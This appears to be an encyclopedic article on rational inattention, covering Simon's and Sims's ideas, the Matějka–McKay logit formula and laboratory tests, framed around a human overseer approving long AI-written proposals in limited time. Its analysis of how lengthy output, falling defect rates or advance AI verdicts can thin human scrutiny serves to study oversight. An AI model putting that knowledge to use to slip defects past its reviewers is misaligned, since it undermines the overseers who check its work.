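# Rational inattention and human decision makers who receive AI advice

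## Scarce attention and the idea of rational inattention

Rational inattention is a theory in economics about how people make decisions when they have more information than they can process. It assumes that people choose what to attend to by weighing how much a piece of information would help the decision against the effort of taking it in. The American macroeconomist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in papers from 1998 and 2003 to explain why prices and household spending react so slowly to news. The same reasoning can apply to anyone who must act quickly on a long document, including one written by an AI system.

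Suppose an AI system proposes a change to how a company's payment software stores customer records. The proposal is forty pages long, and an overseer has ten minutes to approve or reject it. She reads the summary, looks at the test results, skims the rest and approves it. She misses an accurate warning on page 31 that the change can lose records when two payments arrive at once. Although the document is complete, the warning doesn't affect her decision, because an AI that only gives information can affect the outcome only through the part its reader takes in.

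This case is invented. Sims wrote about households and firms, and applying his theory to AI oversight is an inference from his work.

### Simon on what information uses up

Herbert Simon argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and somebody has to decide where the attention goes. He compared this to a pair of rabbits, one male and one female, that his neighbours had bought for their daughter. As the rabbits multiplied, lettuce would become scarce.

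The reader therefore bears most of the cost of information. In a passage that Conversable Economist (2015) reprints, Simon described telling his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The result alarmed them, he reported, but not enough for anyone to cancel a subscription.

Organisations tend to forget that information takes attention to read. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events became busy. The office bought much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could read what the new printers would produce. Simon wanted designers to start by asking how much information a system would allow people not to see. He argued that a computer or a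 new department relieves the rest of an organisation only if "it listens and thinks more than it speaks", a line that the essay *Information and Attention* also quotes. An AI that reads two thousand files and produces one accurate page meets that standard, but it may well fail if it answers a one-line request with forty pages.

The economist Martin Shubik, a discussant at the same session, said that full financial accounts do not protect the average shareholder, and that one can easily swindle the unwary with details and footnotes they do not understand. Simon's defence against fast talkers was his father's rule never to sign in the presence of a salesman. The rule gives a person time to find the flaw in the argument, but the overseer with ten minutes does not have that time.

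Simon measured attention in hours, but two readers can spend an hour on the same document and learn very different amounts.

### What Sims wanted to explain

Sims came to the subject from macroeconomics. Firms and households respond slowly and smoothly to changes in costs, incomes and interest rates, but each also behaves somewhat randomly. Economists had explained the slowness with menu costs (the expense of changing a price), other adjustment costs, and delays in getting or acting on information. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) objected that these explanations fit the data only when they are made elaborate in ways that are hard to connect to observation or intuition. He pointed out that most people come across far more economically relevant information every day than they ever respond to, and they may be slow because they cannot attend to it all.

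Sims made this precise using information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Shannon showed that every communication channel, whether a wire, a radio link or a messenger service, has a capacity, which is the maximum rate at which it can carry information, whatever the content. Capacity can be measured in bits per second, the unit used for internet connections. Sims modelled a person as a channel with finite capacity. The abstract of *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) reports that this limit can play much the same role in a model as a cost of adjustment.

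Suppose that a manager's costs rise by 10%, that she would want to raise her price by the same percentage, and that she tracks costs only roughly. Because her reading of costs is noisy, she gives it a weight of 60% and gives the remaining 40% to what she believed before. On average, her price then rises by 6%. If the cost increase lasts, each later reading closes an average of 60% of the remaining gap, so the price climbs gradually even though nothing prevents her from changing it at once. The noise in her readings also adds random errors to her price.

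Sims died on 14 March 2026, aged 83. He shared the 2011 Nobel prize with Thomas Sargent for work on cause and effect in the macroeconomy rather than rational inattention. The obituary from his university, Princeton, *Christopher Sims, revolutionary macroeconomist, Nobel laureate and generous mentor, dies at 83* (2026), mentions rational inattention only briefly, among his further research interests.

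### Measuring information in bits

The right action depends on whether the proposal is defective, which the overseer does not know. This unknown fact is called the state. Suppose one in ten of the AI's earlier proposals had a serious defect. Her prior, the probability she assigns to a defect before she opens the document, is therefore 10%.

A signal is anything whose content varies with the state, such as a test result, a warning in the text or the AI's own verdict. Suppose the test results look odd for 80% of defective proposals and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 100 are defective and 900 are sound, so 80 defective proposals and 90 sound ones have odd results. If she sees an odd result, the chance of a defect rises to 80 in 170, or 47%. If the results look normal, it falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4%. These revised probabilities are her posteriors.

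Entropy measures how uncertain she is. For a state with several possible values, each with its own probability p, the formula is

H = − Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over the possible values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A certainty has an entropy of 0. A 10% chance of a defect comes to about 0.47 bits, less than the coin, because someone who always guesses "sound" will already be right nine times out of ten. There is a practical meaning behind the figure. With the best possible code, a clerk could record which of 1,000 such proposals were defective in roughly 470 yes-or-no digits, where 1,000 coin tosses would need all 1,000. (Economists often use natural logarithms instead and count in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

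Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy about one variable from learning another. The fall is an average, and individual results can raise entropy. An odd test result raises the overseer's entropy to nearly 1 bit, because it leaves her at 47%, close to even odds. A normal result lowers it to 0.16 bits. Odd results occur 17% of the time and normal ones 83%, so her entropy after the test averages about 0.31 bits. It was 0.47 bits before the test, so the results carry 0.16 bits of information about the state.

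Bits aren't weighted by importance, so a bit about the document's typeface counts the same as a bit about lost customer records. The decision maker cares about the records and ignores the typeface because only the records affect the payoff from her decision.

### Available information and absorbed information

The 0.16 bits are available to the overseer, but she may not absorb them. In *Rational Inattention*, a survey of the field, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) treat this distinction between available and absorbed information as one of the two cornerstones of Sims's work. People can have the whole internet available to them and still process very little of it.

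Suppose she skims and misses half of the odd results. She now notices something odd for 40% of defective proposals and 5% of sound ones, and the information she absorbs drops from 0.16 to about 0.06 bits. When she notices an odd result, the chance of a defect is still 47%. But noticing nothing reassures her less, because the chance of a defect is then 6.6% instead of 2.4%. Statisticians call such a noisier version of a signal a garbling, and it can never carry more information than the original. An inattentive reader in effect garbles whatever an adviser shows her, even when it is presented clearly.

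Sims separated the cost of human processing from the cost of what he called wiring, such as subscriptions and data lines, and from the cost of investigation. The head of a drug company may approve a clinical trial to see whether a new drug beats existing treatments, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each answer is 50-50 beforehand, each action yields exactly one bit, but the two clearly don't cost the same. Rational inattention covers only the cost of processing information that is already available. It applies when the overseer reads page 31, but not to the expense of commissioning a new test to find out whether the software loses records, which bits measure poorly.

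### A capacity limit or a price

Researchers model scarce attention in two ways. One is a capacity limit, which is a fixed ceiling on how much the person can absorb, such as 0.1 bits per proposal. Sims used a limit of this kind in 2003. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, most recent papers instead let the person absorb as much as she chooses but subtract a certain amount of utility, written λ (lambda), for each bit. A hurried or tired reader has a high λ.

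The price of attention can be expressed in money. Assume that approving a sound proposal gains the company $100, approving a defective one loses $500, and rejecting gains and loses nothing. If the overseer approves without reading, the expected payoff is $40. If she reads the test results properly and rejects whenever they look odd, it is $71 before subtracting the cost of her attention. The 0.16 bits she takes in are therefore worth $31 to her in this decision. At $100 per bit, they cost about $16, so reading is the better option, with a net payoff of about $55. At $300 per bit, they cost about $49, so approving unread is the better of these two options.

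For a single decision the two formulations are closely related, because a person at her ceiling behaves as if each bit had a cost equal to what one more bit of capacity would be worth to her. They differ when circumstances change. If all the sums at stake double, someone with a constant cost per bit will read more, while someone already at her ceiling cannot. Under a ceiling, attention to one matter also reduces the attention available for others. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of investors with a fixed amount of attention, who turn from a healthy market to watch one in distress and so spread trouble between them. With a constant cost per bit, the two markets would stay independent. If overseers work under a ceiling, one difficult proposal in the morning will mean they read the others less well. In practice, fatigue may put people somewhere in between, with each further bit costing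 more than the one before. Researchers disagree about whether the cost of attention should depend on bits at all.

### Choosing which mistakes to avoid

Economists had long modeled people who see the world imperfectly before Sims's theory of rational inattention. In the older models, the economist decides in advance what form the imperfection takes, usually random noise of a given size around the truth. Luo and Young (2014) compare such a model with rational inattention and find that people respond slowly to change in both. In Sims's theory, however, the person chooses the noise herself by deciding which mistakes to guard against, since she cannot avoid them all.

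Maćkowiak and colleagues use the example of a bank balance. Someone who faces heavy overdraft fees will look closely when the figure is in red or has a minus sign, but will hardly notice whether a healthy balance is a little higher or lower than last week. A model with fixed noise would make her equally vague about both. Sims found something similar in a small model of saving. His savers' utility rises linearly with consumption and is discounted over time, so they would like to spend all their wealth at once but cannot spend more than they have. They devote capacity to learning their exact wealth only as far as it helps them know where that limit is. When mutual information is the cost, the best strategy for choosing among a few actions follows a version of the logit formula that economists already used to describe consumer choice.

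Because people choose how much noise to accept, the noise changes with the situation. An overseer's error rate in a test on one set of proposals may not hold for another set where defects are rarer or the stakes are lower, because the same person will read differently.

Rational inattention differs from laziness because a rationally inattentive overseer reads less where reading does least for the decision, whereas a lazy one would skimp regardless of the stakes. The Dallas Fed (2011) gives the example of emails from a friend and from the boss; someone who reads one more carefully than the other is rationing her attention. In some cases, ignoring information does not make the decision any worse. If only 1% of the proposals in the overseer example are defective, an odd test result raises the chance of a defect to about 7.5%. With the payoffs above, rejection makes sense only when that chance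 exceeds one in six, so she would approve whatever the results were. The results are therefore of no use to her even if reading them takes no effort, though an auditor who found that she had skipped them might well accuse her of negligence.

A more serious objection is that a person with limited powers of thought can hardly work out how best to use them. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that the theory describes people as if they had worked this out, and that it should fit best where decisions repeat and people have had time to learn what deserves their attention. A personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to read. A driver is unlikely to pick out exactly the most useful facts in the second after a neighbouring car bursts a tyre and spins out of control. The theory can therefore reasonably be applied to an overseer on her two-hundredth routine proposal, provided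 that she has found out how her earlier decisions turned out. It is much less likely to fit when she has ten minutes to judge a kind of proposal she has never seen.

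## How a rationally inattentive person decides

An overseer reviewing a routine proposal has to decide what to look for in it and then whether to approve it. Rational inattention treats these two decisions as one problem, because she can plan her reading around what she would do with each possible result. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solves this problem for any finite list of actions, with a formula for how often she takes each action in each state.

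### The problem she solves

Write x for the state, a for the action and U(a, x) for what the action pays in that state. The prior gives each state a probability g(x). Her plan is a joint distribution f(a, x), the probability that the state is x and she chooses a. With two states and two actions, the plan consists of four numbers: the shares of sound proposals she approves, sound ones she rejects, defective ones she approves and defective ones she rejects, each as a fraction of all proposals. She picks the plan that maximises

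Σ f(a, x) U(a, x) − λ I(a; x)

where the sum runs over every combination of action and state, and I(a; x) is the mutual information between them. The sum on its own is her gross utility. Subtracting the cost of attention gives her net utility.

The plan must be consistent with her prior. If one proposal in ten is defective, the two numbers for defective proposals have to total 10%, because reading doesn't change how many are defective, only how she divides them between approval and rejection. Her posteriors, weighted by how often she reaches each one, therefore average to her prior.

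Otherwise she may choose any plan. Approving everything needs no information, because her action doesn't vary with the state. Catching every defect without rejecting a sound proposal needs the full 0.47 bits of entropy per proposal. Matějka and McKay motivate the cost of information by imagining someone who learns by asking yes-or-no questions that all cost the same. If she asks them efficiently, the average number she needs is proportional to mutual information. An overseer who can question the AI comes closer to this ideal than one who has only the forty-page document.

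### One signal for each action

The problem above omits signals because in the best plan no two signals lead to the same action. Suppose the overseer distinguishes two equally common kinds of warning. The chance of a defect is 90% after one and 60% after the other, and she rejects the proposal in both cases. The entropy of her belief about the defect averages 0.72 bits after a warning. If she stops telling the warnings apart, the chance of a defect after either is 75%, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. She still rejects the same proposals but absorbs 0.09 fewer bits of information per warning.

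The general proof in Matějka and McKay follows the same steps. If an action is best after each of two signals, it is also best when she knows only that one of the two occurred, so merging the signals doesn't change her expected payoff. Merging also lowers the cost because entropy is strictly concave, meaning that the entropy of an average belief is higher than the average entropy of the separate beliefs.

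The result assumes that she needs the information only for this verdict. If she must also report how serious a defect is, "reject as minor" and "reject as serious" become separate actions, and it may be worth distinguishing minor defects from serious ones. An overseer who only has to approve or reject a proposal may be unable to explain what was wrong with one she rightly rejected.

### The logit formula

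Let P(a|x) be the probability that she chooses a when the state is x, and P(a) the overall probability that she chooses a, averaged over the states. Mutual information is then

I(a; x) = Σ g(x) P(a|x) ln [P(a|x) / P(a)]

measured in nats. From here on, λ is a price per nat.

If she raises P(a|x) slightly, she gains the payoff U(a, x) a little more often, but she pays for more attention and has less probability left for other actions in that state. Write m(x) for what that probability is worth to her. In the best plan, for every action she uses,

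U(a, x) − λ ln [P(a|x) / P(a)] = m(x)

Solving for P(a|x), and setting m(x) so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1, gives the Matějka–McKay formula:

P(a|x) = P(a) exp(U(a, x)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(U(b, x)/λ)

with the sum running over all the actions b.

The formula is easier to read as odds. In any state, the odds of choosing one action over another equal the overall odds multiplied by exp(payoff difference/λ). When the right action pays 1 more than the wrong one, the multiplier is about 7 at λ = 0.5, 12 at λ = 0.4 and 148 at λ = 0.2. She always takes the best action as λ approaches zero, but as λ grows without limit she ignores the state and takes the action that looked best beforehand.

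When the options look alike beforehand, their overall probabilities are equal and cancel out, which leaves the ordinary logit model. One standard justification for that model assumes people misjudge each option by a random error with an extreme-value distribution, but Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological reason for errors to follow that distribution. Rational inattention gives the same formula without assuming any error distribution.

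Maćkowiak and colleagues apply it to an employer who can hire an applicant of unknown value or choose an alternative of known value. Suppose the applicant is equally likely to be better or worse than the alternative by any given amount. The employer then has about a 73% chance of hiring an applicant who is better by λ, and about a 95% chance of hiring one who is better by 3λ. Most mistakes involve applicants who are about as good as the alternative, so the employer loses little by choosing wrongly.

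The exponential form depends on mutual information being the cost. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) derives a parallel formula for a much wider family of costs, with a different function in place of the exponential. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, rational inattention can reproduce the choices of any model in which people add random errors to the payoffs. A mutual information cost also implies that if she ever chooses an action, she has some chance of choosing it in every state. So if she ever approves proposals, there is some chance that she approves a defective one, however bad it is, as long as the loss is finite. Under some other costs, she can rule an action out completely in some states, as *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) points out.

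### Finding the overall probabilities

The formula contains P(a), which is also part of her plan, so it is not yet a full solution. P(a) has to equal the average of P(a|x) over the states, a condition that *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) calls a fixed-point restriction. One way to find P(a) is to start with a guess, use the formula to calculate P(a|x), average that over the states to get a new P(a), and repeat. Information theorists call this the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

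In an invented example, 10% of proposals are defective, a correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and λ is 0.4. The results below are calculated from the model, not measured in people. If we first guess that the overseer rejects half of all proposals, the formula implies that she rejects 92% of the defective ones and 7.6% of the sound ones, or 16% overall. If we then use 16% as the guess, she rejects 70% of the defective ones and 1.5% of the sound ones, or 8.4% overall. The next round gives an overall rate of 5.9%, and the rate eventually settles at 2.8%.

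With only two states and two actions there is a shortcut. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, give a closed form for this case. If d is the defect rate, then

P(reject) = d / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − d) / (e^(1/λ) − 1)

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. If it is negative, she never rejects.

### When she approves without reading

Once an action's probability is zero, it stays zero, because each round of the algorithm multiplies the old probability by a factor. "Always approve" satisfies the logit formula at any λ, even when she would do better to read, so a further test is needed to determine which actions belong in the best plan.

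Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the conditions that complete the solution. For each action a, compute

Σ g(x) exp(U(a, x)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(U(b, x)/λ)

where the outer sum runs over the states and the inner one over the actions. For every action she uses, the result must be exactly 1. For every action she leaves out, it must be 1 or less. A result above 1 means that her current plan performs badly in states where a pays well, so she should start using a. The actions with positive probability make up the active set, which Caplin and colleagues call the consideration set. She never chooses the others in any state.

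For an overseer who approves everything, the test for rejection comes to 0.1 × e^(1/λ) + 0.9 × e^(−1/λ). At λ = 0.5 this is 0.86, which is below 1, so rejection stays out of the active set and she approves every proposal unread. At λ = 0.4 it is 1.29, which is above 1, so she should read. The threshold is about λ = 0.455. Equivalently, Boyacı and colleagues show that review stops when the defect rate is at or below 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)).

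| Price of attention (λ, per nat) | Defect rate at or below which she stops reviewing | Defects she catches | Sound proposals she rejects | Information she absorbs per proposal | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 90% |
| 0.4 | 7.6% | 26% | 0.2% | 0.08 bits | 92.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 94% | 0.07% | 0.41 bits | 99.3% |

*Calculated for a defect rate of 10%.*

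Learning the truth about every proposal would raise her accuracy from 90% to 100%, a gain of 0.1, but at λ = 0.5 the model deducts 0.16 for the attention required. The model also rules out every partial reading, because each would gain her less than the model deducts for it.

At λ = 0.4 she reads, but she still approves 74% of the defective proposals. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain such behaviour as a bias, in which the overall probability of choosing an action, P(a), has the same effect as adding λ ln P(a) to its payoff. Here the bias towards approval is worth 1.4, which is more than the value of a correct verdict.

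She also gains almost nothing by reading at this attention cost. Reading raises her accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which is worth 0.024, but the attention costs her 0.023. If she stopped reading, she would be almost as well off, but her company would receive 26 more defects per thousand proposals. The defects hurt the company, which doesn't bear her attention cost, so the two may disagree about how much she should read.

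### How stakes and defect rates change her reading

Multiplying every payoff by a number affects her choices in the same way as dividing λ by that number. If a correct verdict were worth 2.5 instead of 1, the overseer with λ = 0.5 would catch 94% of the defects rather than approve everything unread. If she had a capacity limit instead, she could not read more however high the stakes.

How much an overseer reads depends on her uncertainty as well as the stakes. At λ = 0.4, an overseer who reads at all ends up believing there is either a 92.4% chance of a defect, in which case she rejects, or a 7.6% chance, in which case she approves. These two probabilities are the same for any defect rate between them. If 20% of proposals were defective instead of 10%, she would read more and catch 68% of the defects. Fewer defects would then get past her, about 65 per thousand proposals compared with 74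 at the lower rate.

An AI that halves its defect rate from 20% to 10% can therefore cause more defects to get through, because its overseer reads less carefully and misses more than twice the share of defects she did before. If the rate falls again to 5%, she stops reading and all 50 defects per thousand proposals get through. Whether more defects get through depends on how much effort reading takes and on both kinds of mistake being equally bad. An AI's verdict on a particular proposal can also make its overseer read less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows that advice can lower people's gross utility when they receive it before putting effort into learning for themselves.

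When one mistake costs more than the other, she guards more against it. With the earlier payoffs of $100 for approving a sound proposal and −$500 for approving a defective one, and attention costing $100 per bit, her best plan is to approve when the chance of a defect falls to 1.6% and to reject when it reaches only 51%. She catches 87% of the defects but also rejects 9% of the sound proposals. Because sound proposals are far more common, almost half of her rejections are mistakes. An auditor who looked only at her rejections would think her careless, although she is avoiding losses five times as large.

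All of this depends on what she believes the defect rate to be. With λ = 0.4, an overseer who thinks that 5% of proposals are defective reads none of them, even if the true rate is 10%. She may never discover the error, because she isn't reading the proposals. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory still applies when priors are mistaken, but that the mistakes can do more harm because they also misdirect attention.

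Melo studies a person who doesn't fully trust her prior. This person considers a range of priors around it and chooses the plan that does best under the worst of them. The logit formula still holds, with the worst prior in place of the original one. For an overseer who values both kinds of correct verdict equally, the worst prior is the highest defect rate in her range, provided it is below 50%. If she expects a defect rate of 5% but thinks it could be as high as 20%, she will read as carefully as someone who expects 20%.

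### Choosing among many options

With more options, the active set is often much smaller than the full list. In a 2016 draft of their paper, Caplin and colleagues describe a buyer choosing among ten goods, exactly one of which is high quality. That one is worth 1 to him, and the others are worth nothing. The first good is the most likely to be the high-quality one, and each later good is 80% as likely as the one before. At λ = 1, he considers only the first three.

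By his prior, these three have chances of 22%, 18% and 14% of being the good one, so there is a 45% chance that the good one is among the seven he ignores. He learns nothing about which of those seven it might be. He also makes mistakes among the three he considers. He chooses the first far more often than the third, but he learns just enough that whichever he picks is the good one about 31% of the time.

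As the price of attention rises, a buyer can drop an option and later return to it. In another example from the draft, a safe option pays 5.5 for certain, while each of five risky ones pays 10 or nothing with equal probability. At λ = 1 the buyer sometimes picks each of the six, and he takes the safe option mostly when he has good reason to think that all five risky ones are bad. At λ = 2 finding that out is no longer worth the attention, so he never picks the safe option. At λ = 20 he sometimes picks it again, now because it saves him from having to study the risky ones. At λ = 30 he always picks it. How often someone picks a safe option is therefore poor evidence of how carefully he has looked at the alternatives.

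Adding an option can even make a person more likely to choose one she already had. Matějka and McKay give an example with two actions. The first pays 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and the second pays one half in both states. If state 1 is likely enough, she takes the second action without investigating. If she is then offered a third action with a large gain in state 1 and an equally large loss in state 2, she has good reason to find out the state. When it seems to be state 2, she may take the first action, which she never chose before. Models that add random errors to fixed payoffs cannot produce this result. Similarly, an overseer who starts reading proposals because a new option raises the stakes may reject some that she used to approve.

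### Red buses and blue buses

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu criticised the ordinary logit model for how it treats duplicates. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between a train and a red bus and takes each half the time. The operator then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The logit model gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so adding a duplicate bus lowers the predicted probability of taking the train from one half to one third.

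A rationally inattentive traveller still takes the train half the time. He knows that the two buses have the same payoff, even if he doesn't know what it is, so he has no reason to tell them apart. Matějka and McKay prove that the two buses together receive exactly the probability that the single bus had. He doesn't care how it is divided between them. The proof assumes he knows they are duplicates before he starts. Similarly, if an AI offers its overseer three versions of one plan, she shouldn't be more likely to choose that plan, provided she can see without effort that the versions are the same.

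Matějka and McKay also consider buses whose speeds may differ. Each bus is fast or slow with equal probability. A fast bus is worth 1 to the traveller, a slow bus 0, and the train 1/2. If the buses are always equally fast, the traveller treats them as one option. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, he uses all his attention to find the fast one and never takes the train.

He can ignore the train even though it is sometimes the best choice. When the correlation between the speeds of the buses is −0.4, both buses are slow 15% of the time. The train would be better on those days, but at λ = 0.4 he never takes it, because working out when to take it would require more attention than the benefit justifies.

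### How much attention a quantity receives

Many decisions involve choosing an amount, such as a price, rather than an option from a list. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager whose costs change by an unknown amount x. She would like to change her price by ax, but changes it by y, and her loss is r(ax − y)², where a measures how strongly costs should affect the price and r measures how much errors matter. Before she gathers any information about x, she believes it is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ².

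With a quadratic loss and normal uncertainty, her best signal is the true value plus normally distributed noise. She gives this signal a weight ξ between 0 and 1, and her price moves on average by ξ times the ideal amount. A weight of ξ leaves a fraction 1 − ξ of the variance unresolved, so she maximises

−ra²σ²(1 − ξ) − (λ/2) ln [1/(1 − ξ)]

The first term is her expected loss and the second is the cost of attention. Setting the derivative to zero gives the attention weight:

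ξ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²))

The earlier example assumed that the manager gave her reading of costs a weight of 60%. The formula gives the weight she would choose. Suppose 60% is her best choice when a = 1. If the standard deviation of her costs doubles, their variance quadruples and the weight rises to 90%. If the standard deviation halves instead, the weight falls to zero and she stops tracking costs. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt used this effect to explain why firms respond more strongly to their own circumstances than to the wider economy. Conditions specific to a firm are more volatile, so firms pay more attention to them.

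Differences in importance can lead to proportionally larger differences in behaviour. Suppose a second cost is as volatile as the first and should affect the price twice as strongly, so that a = 2. She gives it a weight of 90%, and her price responds three times as strongly as it does to the first cost. She does not respond to an equally volatile cost with a = 0.6.

The formula also implies that she ignores small issues. Her expected loss from ignoring x is ra²σ², and the weight is zero whenever this loss is λ/2 or less. She may therefore ignore ten unrelated issues, each needing its own response, even when her expected losses from them total 5λ. If a single issue carried the same expected loss, she would give it a weight of 90%.

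## What experiments show about how people ration attention

The formulas for reading and approving describe what an overseer would do if the theory were right. To check them, a researcher must know the true state in every case and watch the same person decide many times. Few workplaces keep such records, so economists mostly test them in laboratories, with tasks much simpler than reviewing software.

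### Counting coloured balls

In a typical experiment, from *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018), students at New York University and Columbia University saw a screen with 100 balls, some red and some blue. They knew beforehand how likely each possible number of red balls was, for instance that there would be either 49 or 51 with equal probability. They then chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red balls. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right almost every time. Very few did. The rest gave up some accuracy to save time and effort.

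Experimenters can't directly observe what a student learned from a screen, but if she faces the same problem many times, they can observe how often she takes each action in each state. This frequency is the P(a|x) in the Matějka–McKay formula. Dean and Neligh gave each student 50 to 75 rounds of each problem and rearranged the balls every time so that nobody could memorise a pattern.

Where the size of the reward mattered, the experiments rewarded participants with probability points, each worth a 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who maximises expected utility values 40 points exactly eight times as much as 5 points, but may not value $40 eight times as much as $5.

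### The two tests

Rational inattention theory allows each person a different, hidden cost of attention, but it still rules out some behaviour. Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (published in its final form in 2015), worked out the conditions for choices to fit the theory. These conditions are both necessary and sufficient, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* notes, so choices meet them exactly when some cost of attention can explain those choices.

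One condition, "no improving action switches", is that each choice is the best one given what the person learned. Take all the occasions on which she chose a, and work out how often each state occurred among them:

P(x|a) = g(x) P(a|x) / P(a)

For every other available action b, it must then be true that

Σ P(x|a) U(a, x) ≥ Σ P(x|a) U(b, x)

with the sums running over the states. If both kinds of correct verdict are worth the same to an overseer, at least half of the proposals she rejects must be defective. Otherwise she could do better by approving those proposals, without reading any more carefully.

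The other condition, "no improving attention cycles", is that she could not gain by swapping her attention between problems. Write G(i, j) for the gross utility she would get in problem i if she had learned what she actually learned in problem j and then acted on it as well as possible. For two problems with the same prior, the condition is

G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1)

To see why, let K(1) and K(2) be the unknown costs of what she learned in problems 1 and 2. In problem 1 she preferred what she learned there to what she learned in problem 2, so G(1, 1) − K(1) ≥ G(1, 2) − K(2). By the same reasoning, G(2, 2) − K(2) ≥ G(2, 1) − K(1) in problem 2. Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1). With more than two problems, no chain of swaps in what she learned may raise the sum of the G terms.

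If two problems differ only in the reward r for a correct answer, gross utility is r times accuracy, and the condition becomes

(r₂ − r₁)(accuracy₂ − accuracy₁) ≥ 0

A test of rational inattention requires that accuracy not fall when the reward rises. People who do worse at high stakes because of nerves fail it, but people who are equally accurate at every reward pass, even if they never look at the screen. Passing therefore shows only that some cost of attention could explain the choices.

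### An extra option that makes people look

Dean and Neligh based their first experiment on Matějka and McKay's argument that a new option can make an old one more popular. They gave 28 students a choice between a safe option worth 50 points and an option b, which was worth slightly more than 50 points if there were 51 red balls and less than 50 if there were 49. Finding out the number of red balls could gain a student at most 5 points. In a separate block of rounds, the students also had an option c, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. Option c made it worthwhile to check the number, and a student who found 51 red balls had a reason to choose b.

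With 51 red balls on the screen, students chose option b 28% of the time when option c was absent and 56% of the time when it was available. With 49 red balls, where b is a mistake, the figures were 5% and 7%, a difference that chance could explain. If perception were equally noisy whatever was at stake, adding an option could not make people choose an existing one more often, so the students must have looked harder because of c. Only seven students faced each of the four versions of the payoffs, but the average rate of choosing b rose in all four, and 39% of individual students showed a statistically significant increase.

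### Paying more for correct answers

The second experiment tested the effect of rewards. Fifty-two students judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, in 50 rounds at each of four rewards: 5, 40, 70 and 95 points towards a $40 prize. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Eighty-one percent of the students showed no significant violation of either Caplin–Dean condition, 17% violated only the condition on attention, and 2% violated only the condition on choices.

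The students differed widely. Some stayed near 50% accuracy at both the lowest and the highest reward, while others were nearly perfect even for 5 points. For 29% of the students, the best-fitting model assumed they learned nothing. The incentives were also small. Only one of the 200 questions counted for payment, so a correct answer was worth about one cent on average at 5 points and about 19 cents at 95 points.

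These results bear on whether people have a fixed capacity for attention or find that greater accuracy takes more effort. Caplin, Martin and colleagues point out in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2026) that someone with a fixed limit should be equally accurate at every reward in a task like this, because accuracy up to the limit takes no extra effort. Dean and Neligh's students earned an average of 3.34 points per question at the 5-point reward. They would have earned 3.77 with the accuracy they reached at 95 points, so they could have done better at the lower reward but didn't make the effort.

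Caplin, Martin and colleagues reject a fixed limit on attention for most of the tasks they examined. One of their datasets came from *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018), in which people judged whether a screen of 24 polygons contained more seven-sided or more nine-sided ones. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% as the reward rose from 1 to 32 points towards a $10 prize, and it rose more in the easier versions of the task. In a task of estimating an angle, however, the reward had no detectable effect. Someone counting balls can count them again, but staring at an angle for longer doesn't reveal its size. By analogy, higher stakes could well help an overseer find a warning late in a long document, which she only has to read, but may not help her judge a design she lacks the expertise to assess.

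Rewards can also change what people look for. Dean and Neligh describe a 2017 experiment by Sandro Ambuehl in which people could learn about a transaction's consequences before deciding whether to take part. Higher payments for taking part led them to skew their search towards reasons to accept. They wrongly accepted more transactions and wrongly refused fewer, and both changes were larger than the payment alone would have caused. A company that rewards its overseers for each approval might see a similar effect.

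### Estimating the price of attention

If the cost of attention is mutual information at a constant price, choices reveal that price. Suppose a correct choice pays s, a wrong one pays nothing, and the two states are equally likely. The Matějka–McKay formula then gives odds of e^(s/λ) that a choice is correct, so

λ = s / ln [accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

When one state is more common, the bias towards the action that suits it multiplies the odds of choosing that action by the same amount in both states, so it disappears if we divide the odds in one state by the odds in the other. With a the correct action in state 1 and b the correct action in state 2,

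ln { [P(a|1) / P(b|1)] / [P(a|2) / P(b|2)] } = 2s/λ

λ is twice the stake divided by the log odds ratio, because the stake favours a in state 1 and b in state 2.

At the 5-point reward, the students in Dean and Neligh's experiment chose action a 74% of the time when it was correct and 40% of the time when it was wrong. The odds of choosing a were therefore 74 to 26 and 40 to 60, a ratio of about 4.3. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1.45, so λ is 10/1.45, or about 7 points per nat.

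| Reward for a correct answer (points) | Chose a when a was correct | Chose a when b was correct | Accuracy | Implied λ (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74% | 40% | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 76% | 34% | 71% | 44 |
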